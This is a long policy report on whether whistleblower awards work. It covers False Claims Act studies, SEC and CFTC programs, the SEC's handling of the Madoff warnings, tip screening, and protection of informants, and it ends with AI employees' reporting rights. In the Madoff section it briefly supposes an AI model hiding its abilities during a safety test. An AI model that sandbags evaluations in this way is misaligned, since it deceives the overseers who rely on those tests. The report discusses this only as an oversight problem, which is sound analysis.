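Award records show who reported and got paid, but not how many of them would have reported without a reward. To find out what difference rewards make, researchers compare places, industries or periods where whistleblowers could expect more money with those where they could expect less. Much of this research concerns the False Claims Act because lawsuits under it usually become public eventually, while the SEC and CFTC keep their tips secret.

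### Court rulings that raised the reward

Three appeals-court rulings created something close to an experiment, because each made a whistleblower suit worth more to the person filing it, but only in that court's region. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, one of 12 regional federal appeals courts, ended the Justice Department's power to veto settlements in whistleblower cases it had not joined. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let damages exceed the amount alleged in the original complaint, and in 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compares the change in those circuits with the change elsewhere over the same years, using 5,138 suits filed from 1994 to 2012.

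After a ruling, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. The average district court received about three a year, so this is roughly one extra suit every five years. Because the rulings changed what whistleblowers could earn but not how the law protected them, this is unusually clear evidence that money by itself brings people forward. The response was small, but these whistleblowers could already collect 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, so introducing awards where none existed might have a larger effect.

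The extra suits do not seem to have been worse than the old ones. The share that the Justice Department joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent. The department also spent 36.5 percent longer investigating, or about five months more on an average of 409 days. Dey and colleagues take the extra time as a sign of better information, because the department can drop a worthless claim quickly. That is reasonable if investigators can recognize a worthless claim, but an agency short of specialists might spend the same five months on a claim that nobody there understands.

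Whistleblower suits might have settled more often even if the whistleblowers knew no more than before. Larger penalties give companies more reason to settle, and after 1994 companies in the Ninth Circuit could sometimes do so without the department's consent. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at False Claims Act cases that the department had brought without a whistleblower, where the rulings had smaller effects.

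Dey and colleagues were more pessimistic in a 2019 version of the paper. Only 30 percent of the suits had settled, and they worried that rewards were attracting many meritless claims. Both versions can be right, because about seven in ten suits produce no settlement at existing rewards, and raising the reward somewhat does not increase that proportion. An agency still needs enough staff to handle the suits that produce no settlement.

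These results are less certain to apply to the SEC, because suing is harder than sending a tip. A False Claims Act whistleblower normally needs a lawyer and may spend years in court, which gives people with weak cases a reason not to sue. Whistleblowers filed 12,643 such suits between 1987 and 2018. The SEC gets roughly that many tips in a single year, even excluding the thousands sent by two people. Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction*, treat court-based and agency-run programs as different ways of separating good information from bad, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

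Dey and colleagues found no sign that larger awards led employees to bypass internal channels, as companies had feared. The share of suits that began with an internal complaint barely changed, and their estimate is consistent with a fall of at most about 1.5 percentage points. But they could count only complaints that ended in a lawsuit, not problems that an employee reported internally and the company fixed.

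### Health care and other industries

Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared industries instead of courts, using their list of large corporate frauds from 1996 to 2004. The American government pays many health-care bills, so an employee who exposes health-care fraud can often sue under the False Claims Act and collect a share of the money recovered. Employees in most other industries had no such prospect. Among frauds that the firm's own management or board did not disclose, employees revealed seven of the 17 in health care (41 percent) but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14 percent).

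The researchers considered three other explanations. Rewards might attract frivolous claims, but only 37 percent of shareholder suits in health care were dismissed or settled cheaply, compared with 58 percent elsewhere. Employees in regulated industries might feel a stronger duty to speak, but regulated industries in general had no more employee whistleblowers than others. Health-care firms might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what executives do, but allowing for this did not shrink the difference.

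Seven cases are still very few, and one executive seems to account for two of them in the researchers' own list of employee whistleblowers, so they are less independent than they look. Only four appear to involve a False Claims Act suit. In the other three, a vice president at HealthSouth may have wanted to limit personal liability, doctors at PhyCor wanted better working conditions, and someone at Tenet stayed anonymous. Excluding the four cases with suits, employees revealed three of 13 frauds, or 23 percent, which is much closer to the figure for other industries and fits the idea that money made the difference. But if employees had kept quiet in two of the seven cases and those frauds had come out in some other way, the health-care figure would have been 29 percent, and the contrast with other industries would look much weaker.

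The same data allow a rough test of protection without payment. Employees revealed 21 of the 114 frauds (18 percent) that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave them protection in July 2002, and five of the 38 (13 percent) that ended afterward. The share revealed by auditors, whose duties had become stricter, rose from 6 to 24 percent. Dyck and colleagues concluded that the protection had no visible effect on employees, but they could easily have missed an effect because they had only five cases from after the change, all within a couple of years of it.

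### Whether the money covers the loss

The economists argue that an award persuades people to report by offsetting what they expect to lose. Dey and colleagues tried to measure both the awards and the losses. They read the complaints of 897 employees who had first raised the problem inside the firm. Of these employees, 37 percent reported being fired, 16 percent being harassed and 10 percent being threatened. Only a fifth reported no retaliation.

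To estimate the expected award, the researchers multiplied the chance of a settlement, the average settlement and the whistleblower's usual share:

18.5% × $3.8 million × 20% ≈ $140,000.

They then compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same firm. The whistleblowers' income was $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower, even ten years later. At $6,500 a year, an award of $140,000 would cover more than two decades of losses. The researchers concluded that the money roughly compensates people for what they give up.

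This conclusion is much less certain than the one about the number of suits. The researchers had no tax or payroll records, so they used the median income of the neighborhood where each person lived. An engineer who lost a well-paid job but kept the house would appear to have lost no income. The $140,000 is also an average across a few people who received large awards and many who received nothing, and successful whistleblowers waited about four years for their money. People who expected the worst retaliation probably never sued, so the sample may understate the harm reporting would do to those who stay silent.

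### Penalties when a whistleblower is involved

A tip can also strengthen a case that officials already have. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared cases with an employee whistleblower to cases without one, among SEC and Justice Department actions over false financial statements. One of its two sources was a set of 934 complaints that employees filed between 2002 and 2010 with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley.

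*Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (ASU Now, 2017), from the university where Call teaches, reports an estimated penalty of $30.5 million for a firm with a whistleblower and $8.7 million for one without. Prison sentences for guilty employees averaged 22.5 months in cases without a whistleblower and 41.9 months in cases with one, and officials began proceedings sooner in these cases.

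None of this measures the effect of money. The complaints predate the first Dodd-Frank awards, and Call and colleagues were not evaluating a reward program. They also could not see whether the SEC had used what a particular employee knew. In 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower, the employee complained only after officials had started asking questions. A late witness can still make a case much stronger, as the SEC and CFTC have often acknowledged when paying awards. But the timing also means a big investigation may have prompted the complaint.

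Whistleblower cases probably differ from others to begin with. More people know about a large fraud, so one of them is more likely to speak, and a large fraud also brings a large penalty. Suppose that whistleblowers had no effect on penalties, and that there were 100 small frauds with a $5 million penalty each and 20 large ones with a $100 million penalty each. If someone complained in a tenth of the small frauds and half of the large ones, the 20 cases with a whistleblower would average $52.5 million and the 100 without one would average $14.5 million. The difference in which frauds drew complaints would by itself produce a ratio of 3.6 to 1, slightly higher than in the published estimates.

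Call and colleagues knew about this problem. An earlier version of their paper, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), adjusts for the length of the violation, the fall in the firm's share price, the number of top executives involved and other factors. These adjustments should remove some of the bias, but only as far as they capture how serious a fraud was. Investigators may know things about its seriousness that aren't in any database.

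Kuvvet (2019), in *Are a few huge outcomes distorting financial misconduct research?*, made a more damaging criticism. When he removed the 11 largest outcomes, about 1 percent of the sample, the association between whistleblowers and penalties disappeared. He also thought researchers should expect serious misconduct, heavy penalties and whistleblowers to occur together, much as serious injuries and ambulance calls do. According to *What happens when frauds are outed because of whistleblowing?* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, the association reversed in some of his tests. The post adds that the 11 cases included 4 to 5 percent of all the cases with a whistleblower, which means about six or seven of the 11 involved one.

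Call and two of his co-authors answered in *A Response to "Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?"* that extreme cases alone did not drive their findings. Some of the blog's readers also rightly objected to the method, because dropping cases based on their outcomes biases the result, and the largest frauds are the ones a regulator most wants to catch. But an average that depends on 11 cases is a poor guide to what a regulator can expect from an ordinary whistleblower. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the original authors had warned about "severe skewness" in the penalties.

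Whistleblowers may also make cases longer. In the 2015 version, cases with a whistleblower lasted about ten months longer from beginning to end. The SEC says some tipsters save its staff time, but insiders could speed up the first steps and still lengthen a case by revealing more to investigate. Large frauds take longer anyway, so the ten months may have little to do with the whistleblower. Still, an agency should not count on tips to reduce its workload.

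### Fraud after Dodd-Frank

Deterrence is harder to measure, because nobody can count the frauds that people decided not to commit. Dodd-Frank also applied to every listed American company at almost the same time, leaving no obvious group for comparison. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state false claims laws to identify one. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws that rewarded people for reporting financial fraud against the state. If a state pension fund owned shares in a company, lying to shareholders could count as such a fraud. Managers of those companies already had to worry about paid whistleblowers, so Dodd-Frank changed less for them than for managers elsewhere.

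Berger and Lee estimated the probability of fraud with the F-score, a measure of how likely it is that someone has manipulated a company's accounts, calculated from the accounts themselves. The probability fell by 12 to 22 percent, relative to the comparison group, at companies that Dodd-Frank newly exposed to paid whistleblowers. If another estimate is right that about 11.2 percent of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time, a 17 percent fall means that the program kept about 1.9 percent of all large listed companies from committing fraud.

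The state laws gave a second test. When a company first became subject to one of them, its estimated probability of fraud fell by 11.5 percent, and the fall was larger where the law offered whistleblowers more money. The larger fall is the best evidence that awards deter fraud, because Dodd-Frank introduced awards and strengthened protection against retaliation at the same time, so a comparison from before and after 2011 cannot easily separate their effects.

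The estimates depend heavily on the F-score. A company can look suspicious without having done anything wrong, and a manager can learn to cheat in ways the score does not detect. The estimates also vary with the details of the study. In an earlier dissertation on the same state laws, Lee estimated a reduction of 7 percent instead of 11.5. Berger and Lee did not count what companies spent on avoiding reports, so they did not establish that the benefit they found exceeded its cost.

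Wiedman and Zhu used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). They studied accruals, the part of a company's profit that does not match cash coming in, which managers can inflate more easily than cash. The agreement between the two studies strengthens the evidence, but both infer behavior from published accounts and could miss the same things.

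Research on Medicare, the American health program for older people, avoids that difficulty because the government has a record of every bill. Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* examines what providers charged before and after several successful whistleblower suits. Settlements worth $1.9 billion led to nearly $19 billion in savings, as other providers stopped billing in the same way. In a case over fraudulent spine surgery, patients' health also improved modestly. This is the strongest evidence that whistleblower suits change behavior beyond the firm that pays. However, the study covered only successful cases, and most suits never settle, so a government should not expect a ten-to-one return from the average suit.

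Awards might also encourage people to let a fraud grow before reporting it. Scheetz and Wall tested this by asking office workers and managers how they would respond to frauds above and below the threshold for an SEC award. Those who knew about Dodd-Frank seemed more inclined to delay reporting. In interviews afterward, some were confused about whether the size of the fraud or the size of the sanctions determined the award, even with the provision in front of them. The study measured intentions about an imaginary fraud, and the SEC can cut an award for delay. But people who misunderstand the threshold may wait for a fraud to reach $1 million when the sanctions would already have been large enough for an award.

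### Money and other motives

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) found in a laboratory experiment that financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to report lawbreaking that profited their organization at the public's expense. Opponents of awards argue that paying people weakens the motives that lead them to report on principle, but the rewards in this experiment did not substantially weaken the effect of expecting other people's approval or disapproval.

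Butler and colleagues found that the prospect of being judged made participants more willing to report when the public understood the harm the lawbreaking caused, and less willing when the public knew less about it. An employee who reports an obscure danger may therefore face disapproval that someone who exposes a familiar fraud does not.

A field experiment in Afghanistan produced less encouraging results about offering money. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked education ministry employees to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work, and offered some of them money for reporting an absence. He also gave some employees examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face, and promised others that the government would never see the reports.

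| What employees believed about their reports | Reported a colleague without payment | Reported a colleague for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues could face penalties | 15% | 10% |
| The government would not see the reports | 6% | 12% |

Payment doubled reporting when a report could harm nobody and reduced it by a third when a report could harm a colleague. Fiorin's explanation is that employees wanted to reduce absence but disliked taking money for hurting someone they worked with. Titmuss expected a similar effect among blood donors. Fiorin found it among actual colleagues, whereas people in a laboratory are usually strangers who will never meet again.

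The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Fiorin's employees were reporting individual coworkers, who were probably no richer than they were, for skipping work. An SEC tipster usually reports a company or its executives for cheating investors. The payment for reporting an absence was also tiny compared with an SEC award, which can be large enough to make up for a lost career. Fiorin's result is a good reason to avoid small payments for reports about colleagues, but a weaker reason to avoid large awards for reports about firms.

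A reward need not go to the whistleblower to increase reporting. Kelly, Lennard and Tian compared cash with rewards that benefit other people, for use in companies' internal programs. Rewards for others also increased reporting, and participants found them no less motivating than cash. There was weak evidence that they worked by making reporting seem more moral. Such rewards would not help a whistleblower who loses a job, but they might suit an employee who wants to report and dislikes the idea of being paid.

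Real whistleblowers often say they considered money only late in the process. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed people who had brought major False Claims Act cases against drug companies. Nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company, and few had started out intending to sue. Bankhead (2010) noted that the study covered only successful cases and that interviewees may have misremembered or given answers that made them look good. People who have received large awards have reason to remember acting from conscience.

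### Frauds with a victim, a loss and a fine

Most of this evidence comes from frauds in which someone lost money and the authorities could make the wrongdoer pay. The effect on the number of lawsuits depends most directly on those payments, because the three court rulings raised rewards by raising what companies had to pay. Where there is no fine to share, a government could pay a fixed sum for a useful warning, but none of these studies tested a payment large enough to make up for a lost career. Fiorin paid for reports that involved no fine, and the payment backfired when the reports had consequences.

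The evidence about the quality of tips depends on a loss that someone can check. The Justice Department investigates a False Claims Act suit together with the agency that paid the bills, which was the Department of Health and Human Services in 56 percent of the suits. That agency can compare an allegation with its own payment records. A warning that an AI model could help someone build a weapon can't be checked against payment records, and if the company has broken no law, it has no case to settle. Researchers and the officials who received such warnings would need another way to tell good ones from bad ones.

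Researchers could not repeat the deterrence studies on AI developers, because the studies require the accounts of many listed companies or the bills of many hospitals. But the reasoning behind them applies wherever the penalty for breaking a rule is larger than the gain, even if there is no victim. The rule could concern safety tests as easily as revenue.

The findings about how people behave at work depend least on money changing hands. Firms retaliate, employees often try to fix a problem internally first, and some dislike being paid to harm a colleague. These reactions are not specific to accounting fraud. Public understanding might have an even stronger effect for AI, where a danger can be highly technical and may not yet have hurt anyone.

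The size of the award is much harder to generalize. Rank-and-file employees brought about 59 percent of the employee suits that Dey and colleagues examined, and an award of $140,000 was nearly three years' pay for a typical employee. The researchers doubted that this would be enough to persuade senior managers. The engineer in the earlier example had an expected loss of $1.2 million, more than eight times the award.

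## Whether an agency can use a tip it lacks the expertise to judge

Award records don't include good tips that officials misread, and those tips usually leave little trace anywhere else. Bernard Madoff's fraud is an exception because, after he confessed in December 2008, investigators could search the SEC's files to learn what its staff had done with the warnings about him.

### The warnings about Madoff

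Madoff ran a well-known share-trading firm in New York and also managed money for private clients. The money-management business was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money. H. David Kotz, then the SEC's Inspector General (its internal watchdog), questioned 122 people and searched about 3.7 million emails. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he told a Senate committee that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, and that its staff had also known about two skeptical press articles from 2001.

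The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, who had managed options strategies for an investment firm in Boston. He sent versions of it to the SEC in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud," listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely."

Madoff claimed to use a strategy called split-strike conversion. He said he bought shares in large companies, bought put options that would pay out if the market fell, and sold call options that gave up part of the gain if it rose. This strategy limits both losses and gains, but returns should still vary from month to month. Madoff instead reported steady profits year after year.

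Madoff would also have needed a very large number of options. If a share index stands at 600, one contract typically covers $60,000 of shares (100 times the index), so protecting $12 billion would take 200,000 contracts. Markopolos argued that Madoff could not have traded the volume he claimed. It took someone familiar with the strategy to think of comparing that volume with the figures exchanges publish, but anyone could have made the comparison.

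Markopolos had no prospect of an award because the SEC's only bounty program at the time covered insider trading. That program had paid $159,537 to five people in two decades, according to Compliance Week, which drew on the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the SEC's Bounty Program* (2010). Skinner (2008), a finance blogger, quotes Markopolos as saying he reported Madoff "because it's the right thing to do."

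An award could hardly have made Markopolos more persistent, but it might have attracted someone from inside the firm. None of the six complaints clearly came from an employee. A clerk who printed statements for trades that never happened could have told the SEC so, and its staff would not have needed to understand options to follow the tip.

The SEC's Boston office passed Markopolos's complaint to New York each time. In an email titled *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, Markopolos (2009) told an SEC official that he did not believe the New York branch chief who investigated it "had the derivatives or mathematical background to understand the violations." The branch chief's defenders answered that the team was well qualified and had started work as soon as the complaint arrived. Kotz largely sided with Markopolos, finding that the relatively inexperienced enforcement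 staff did not appreciate the analysis, doubted it almost immediately, and turned down offers of more evidence. The staff spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures.

### Checks that did not need a mathematician

The SEC's staff could have caught Madoff without mastering options pricing, by asking somebody other than Madoff whether his trades had taken place. Consultants who worked for Kotz considered this the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme, and the staff came close to taking it five times.

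| Inquiry | Outside source | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | The Depository Trust Company, which keeps records of share ownership | Got the company's records from Madoff instead of from the company |
| Washington examination, 2004 | NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body | Drafted a request for trading data but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
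| New York examination, 2005 | A financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that the account had no activity in the period, and did not follow up |
| Enforcement investigation, opened in 2006 | NASD | Learned that Madoff had no options positions on the date in question, and took no further steps |
| The same investigation | European firms that had supposedly traded with Madoff | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

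Kotz thought that a request to the Depository Trust Company in 1992 would very probably have exposed the fraud, 16 years before Madoff confessed.

Markopolos's explanation, that the staff lacked the mathematics, is therefore only partly right. The two replies that arrived both pointed to fraud, so access to evidence was not the problem. A manager who claims to protect billions of dollars with options should hold options or have a very good explanation for why he doesn't. The staff needed a working knowledge of how trades happen and who keeps records of them. Many private firms had that knowledge, and they saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest, even though they had no legal power to demand documents. In the same email, Markopolos passed on a second-hand story about a fund manager who compared Madoff's trade tickets with the options market's record of prices and times, found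 that none matched, and withdrew the fund's money.

All these checks relied on records that Madoff did not control. A supervisor investigating a secret AI training run might find similar records at the cloud company that supplied the computing power. But nobody outside the developer keeps a record of whether a model hid its abilities during a test, so a tip about that would take more expertise to judge than a tip about Madoff's fraud did.

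### What the Inspector General blamed

Kotz blamed the SEC's failure to catch Madoff on the way it planned, staffed and supervised its work. He found no evidence that bribery, friendship or pressure from senior officials had protected Madoff. The 2004 and 2005 examinations started late, with inexperienced teams, and concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's order. When the examiners caught Madoff in contradictions, they often just asked him to explain them. They were not alarmed to discover that his little-known fund business earned far more than his famous trading firm.

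At the hearing where Kotz testified, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Christopher Dodd complained that supervisors had told their offices to look only for frauds they understood. A lack of expertise can waste a tip in this way even when staff take it seriously. The SEC's staff received evidence of one kind of fraud, investigated another that they knew better, and found nothing.

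The failed inquiries also helped Madoff. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his firm. An agency that investigates a good tip badly can therefore do more harm than one that ignores it, because outsiders may take the closed investigation as a sign that the firm is honest.

That September, Kotz's office published a second report, *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009). The office's consultants found that the examination office had no formal procedure for handling tips and that neither examination team had the expertise to recognize the signs of fraud. One team feared legal liability if it contacted the funds that fed money to Madoff. The consultants repeated parts of the examinations and showed that trading data from outside sources would have exposed him.

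The examination office accepted all 37 recommendations. Staff were to vet each tip within 30 days and begin any resulting examination within 60. They were also to check a sample of transactions with an independent third party, and half the staff were to earn an industry certification within three years. For the enforcement division, Kotz was considering a rule that nobody could reject a tip until someone experienced in its subject had reviewed it.

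The SEC also set up an Office of Market Intelligence to collect and analyze tips. Compliance Week reported that tips had previously arrived by email, by telephone and through individual employees, with no good system for tracking them. Congress created the present awards the year after the office was set up, so the SEC began rebuilding its tip-handling system before it started paying large sums for tips.

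### Sorting a thousand tips

A simple calculation shows how much the screener's skill matters. Suppose 20 of an agency's 1,000 tips concern serious violations. A skilled screener recognizes 90 percent of the serious tips and mistakenly forwards 10 percent of the others, while an unskilled screener recognizes 60 percent and mistakenly forwards 30 percent. The skilled screener then forwards 116 tips, 18 of them serious, and the unskilled screener forwards 306, 12 of them serious.

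| | Skilled screener | Unskilled screener |
|---|---|---|
| Serious tips forwarded | 18 | 12 |
| Other tips forwarded | 98 | 294 |
| Total forwarded | 116 | 306 |
| Share of forwarded tips that are serious | 16% | 4% |
| Serious tips lost | 2 | 8 |

The unskilled screener loses four times as many serious tips as the skilled one and gives investigators almost three times as much work. If investigators have time for only 100 tips, picked at random from those they receive, they will find about 16 serious violations with the skilled screener and four with the unskilled one. If the unskilled screener forwarded everything, the agency would lose no serious tips at this stage, but investigators would find only two serious violations in every 100 tips.

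Once its investigators are fully occupied, the unskilled agency gains nothing from more tips of the same quality. If a generous award brought in 2,000 such tips, the investigators would still have time for only 100 and would still find about four serious violations. Better tips would help somewhat. If 40 of the 1,000 tips were serious instead of 20, the unskilled screener would forward 312 tips, 24 of them serious, and the investigators would find about eight serious violations, still only half as many as they would with a skilled screener and the original tips.

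The calculation assumes that investigators recognize every serious violation they investigate. Markopolos's complaint passed the screening but failed at the investigation stage. If the unskilled agency's investigators also recognize only 60 percent of serious violations, they will find about seven of the 20, even with time to investigate all 306 forwarded tips.

### The SEC's load and staff

The SEC received roughly 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, more than 100 every working day. About 12,000 came from the two prolific senders. Staff can probably set most of those aside quickly without technical knowledge, though Markopolos, who was right, also wrote repeatedly.

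At half an hour each, about four full-time employees could read the other 15,000 tips in a year. Following up would take far more staff. If the SEC's tips resembled those in the example, a skilled screener would forward 1,740 of the 15,000 and an unskilled one 4,590. At 40 hours for each initial inquiry, investigating them within a year would take about 39 people with the skilled screener and 102 with the unskilled one. The SEC does not publish its real error rates, so these figures only give a sense of the scale.

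The agency now has fewer people for this work. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, told Congress in 2025 that the staff had shrunk by about 15 percent, to roughly 4,200. Enforcement actions fell 40 percent, from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 348 in fiscal 2026. Of those 348, 235 were standalone cases and 113 were follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people because of an earlier conviction or order.

A smaller staff is only one possible reason for the drop. When the SEC announced the 2026 results, Atkins said the number of actions was not the best measure of success, and the agency's leaders stressed serious fraud and cases against individuals. They also said the enforcement division had hired accountants, technologists and data specialists. These hires could help the division judge technical tips, but the agency did not say how many there were.

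### How the CFTC pays its whistleblower office

The CFTC has lost a larger share of its staff. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, cited figures from the agency's Inspector General showing that full-time staff fell from about 708 to 556 in the year to September 2025. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics (2026) counted 530 in its *Ethics Program Inspection Report*. The CFTC receives far fewer tips than the SEC, but a large award can also use up the money that covers its whistleblower office's running costs.

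The CFTC's Customer Protection Fund must pay awards before the whistleblower office's expenses, and it receives no money from new sanctions while it holds more than $100 million. Suppose it holds $101 million when the CFTC collects a $600 million penalty, so none of the penalty goes into the fund. If the tipster is then awarded 30 percent, the fund owes $180 million and is $79 million short. A tip that leads to a larger case is therefore more likely to leave the office without money to process later tips.

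In 2021, the year the CFTC awarded nearly $200 million to one person, Congress dealt with this by creating a separate account for running costs and letting the agency move up to $10 million into it. That arrangement expired on September 30, 2025, and the unspent money returned to the main fund. The CFTC Office of Inspector General warned in *Management and Performance Challenges Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) that the whistleblower and customer education programs would stop completely if awards emptied the fund. Restarting them could take a long time, and the threat of a shutdown might already be encouraging employees to leave.

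The danger has probably grown since that warning. Without new deposits, paying the roughly $190 million awarded in fiscal 2026 would cut the fund from about $213 million to little more than $20 million. Deposits could then resume only if the CFTC collected suitable penalties at the right time.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and three colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5161 on July 29, 2026. The bill would change how long money in the separate account remains available. Its stated purposes do not mention the $100 million limit, which causes the shortage. A law firm argues in *The CFTC's 2025 Whistleblower Report* (whistleblower.law, 2026) that the program needs a permanent solution rather than temporary ones. The firm would benefit from larger and faster awards, but the Inspector General also suggested basing the fund's size on the awards the agency expects to pay.

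Outsiders do not yet know how well the CFTC judges its tips. Its Inspector General has begun an audit of how the whistleblower program handles tips, investigations and awards, and whether it manages its resources effectively. The audit was still under way at the end of March 2026, according to the CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The audit team then had only one manager and one senior auditor, so the audit itself may be short of staff.

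### Letting the tipster explain

An agency that doesn't understand a tip can ask the person who sent it. Kotz was considering a rule requiring staff to interview the source of every complaint that looked credible. Markopolos would have welcomed one. In the 2005 complaint, he wrote that he was one of very few people in the world with the mathematical background to manage products like Madoff's.

An agency has reason to be cautious about a tip if only the tipster can follow the argument, because it cannot tell whether the tipster is right, mistaken or lying. A competitor might well be able to produce 30 plausible-sounding objections to an honest rival.

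Staff can reduce this problem by asking the tipster what an outsider would find if the tip were true. Markopolos could have answered that the Depository Trust Company would have no record of the shares, and a junior examiner could have checked. The agency then relies on the tipster to design the test but gets the result from someone with no stake in the matter. This works less well when the only evidence is a judgment, such as an opinion that a safety test was too easy. Interviews also take time, and in the earlier example an agency with an unskilled screener would have to interview 306 people instead of 116.

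### Lawyers as screeners

A whistleblower's lawyer can do some of this work before the tip arrives, but how much depends on the size of the possible award. If a tip has a one-in-ten chance of earning a $3.6 million award and the lawyer takes a third, the expected fee is $120,000, which could pay for a forensic accountant as well as the lawyer's own time. If the largest possible award is $450,000, the expected fee at the same odds is $15,000, and a careful lawyer may turn the client away even if the tip is just as likely to be true.

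In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), law professor Alexander Platt argues that the SEC and CFTC have in effect handed much of the work of selecting tips to private lawyers, who operate with little public oversight. He also found that lawyers who bring many cases, including former agency officials, do especially well.

Lawyers the agency knows may simply choose better tips and present them more clearly. But overloaded staff may also pay more attention to names they know. An agency short of expertise has more reason to do this, because it can judge a lawyer's reputation more easily than a derivatives strategy. This would save time and might improve the average tip, but it would disadvantage people like Markopolos in 2000, who had a correct analysis and no record with the agency.

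Lawyers also specialize in work that pays. Securities lawyers have spent more than a decade learning which tips the SEC can use. A new supervisor in a technical field would have to wait for a similar group of lawyers to develop, and those lawyers would need engineers to help them.

### Several reports about the same firm

An agency can sometimes learn from the number of reports without understanding any of them. Suppose again that 2 percent of tips are serious. Suppose also that a firm with a serious violation has a 30 percent chance of attracting a second, independent report, while any other firm has a 3 percent chance. When a second report arrives, the chance that the violation is serious rises to

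(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 17%.

That is about the same as the share of serious tips among those a skilled screener forwards. A third report with the same odds raises the chance to about 67 percent.

The SEC had this kind of corroboration in the Madoff case. Markopolos doubted that Madoff traded the options he claimed. A respected hedge fund manager raised the same doubt in May 2003. In April 2004, examiners reviewing another firm found internal emails in which its employees explained, step by step, why Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading. An official who knew nothing about options could have noticed that three sources were making the same allegation.

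But nobody put the three together. The Washington and New York offices even examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until he told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. A shared database would have cost less than a staff of derivatives experts and might have helped almost as much in this case.

Counting reports works only if they are independent. Two employees who repeat the same rumor provide little more evidence than one, and a competitor can persuade several people to send reports. Waiting for a second report also delays the agency's response, and one may never come if employees are frightened.

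### Acting without exposing the informant

Even an agency that judged every tip correctly would have a reason not to act on all of them in the same way. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, models a wrongdoer who threatens a potential informant. The wrongdoer cannot see the report but can see whether the authorities intervene. If they intervene only after a report, any intervention reveals that someone reported, so the wrongdoer can keep people silent by threatening to punish them whenever the authorities intervene.

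The remedy is to make interventions depend less closely on reports, by sometimes inspecting firms that nobody has reported and sometimes not acting on a report. Suppose an agency oversees 100 firms and has a tip about each of ten of them. At each of those ten, the informant would lose $1 million if inspectors came and the manager carried out a threat to retaliate.

| Inspection policy | Expected inspections | Chance that an inspected firm had an informant | Expected cost of reporting |
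|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm with a tip and no others | 10 | 100% | $1 million |
| Every firm with a tip and 10% of the others | 19 | 53% | $900,000 |
| Half of the firms with a tip and 10% of the others | 14 | 36% | $400,000 |
| Half of all firms | 50 | 10% | Nothing |

The last column depends on how much a report raises the chance of an inspection. Under the third policy, the chance rises from 10 to 50 percent, so reporting adds $400,000 (40 percent of $1 million) to the informant's expected loss. Under the last policy, inspectors are equally likely to come whether or not the informant reports, so the manager's threat no longer deters the informant, but the reports no longer help the agency decide where to inspect.

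The third policy protects informants, but it takes four more inspections than the first and leaves half of the tips without one. Skipping an inspection might be acceptable for a bookkeeping violation but not for an imminent danger to life. An understaffed agency will be tempted to inspect only firms with tips, which is the policy that exposes informants most.

Examiners can also give an informant away by the questions they ask. If a trader reports one false input in a bond model, an examiner who doesn't understand the model may have to ask about that input directly, and the firm can work out who knew about it. An examiner who understands the model can ask for all the inputs as part of a routine review and find the false one without drawing attention to the trader.

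## What AI law lets employees report, and what could fund an award

An AI engineer may see something dangerous at work that breaks no law. Whether the engineer can report it safely then depends on where they work and sometimes on their job description. No AI law now in force pays for such a report, and most fines under these laws are too small to fund an award that would tempt a well-paid specialist.

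### Who can report what

The table compares the main rules as of early December 2026. The New York and Illinois rows describe each state's general whistleblower law, which protects AI developers' staff along with other employees.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious AI accidents | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Court orders and legal fees, with no express right to damages |
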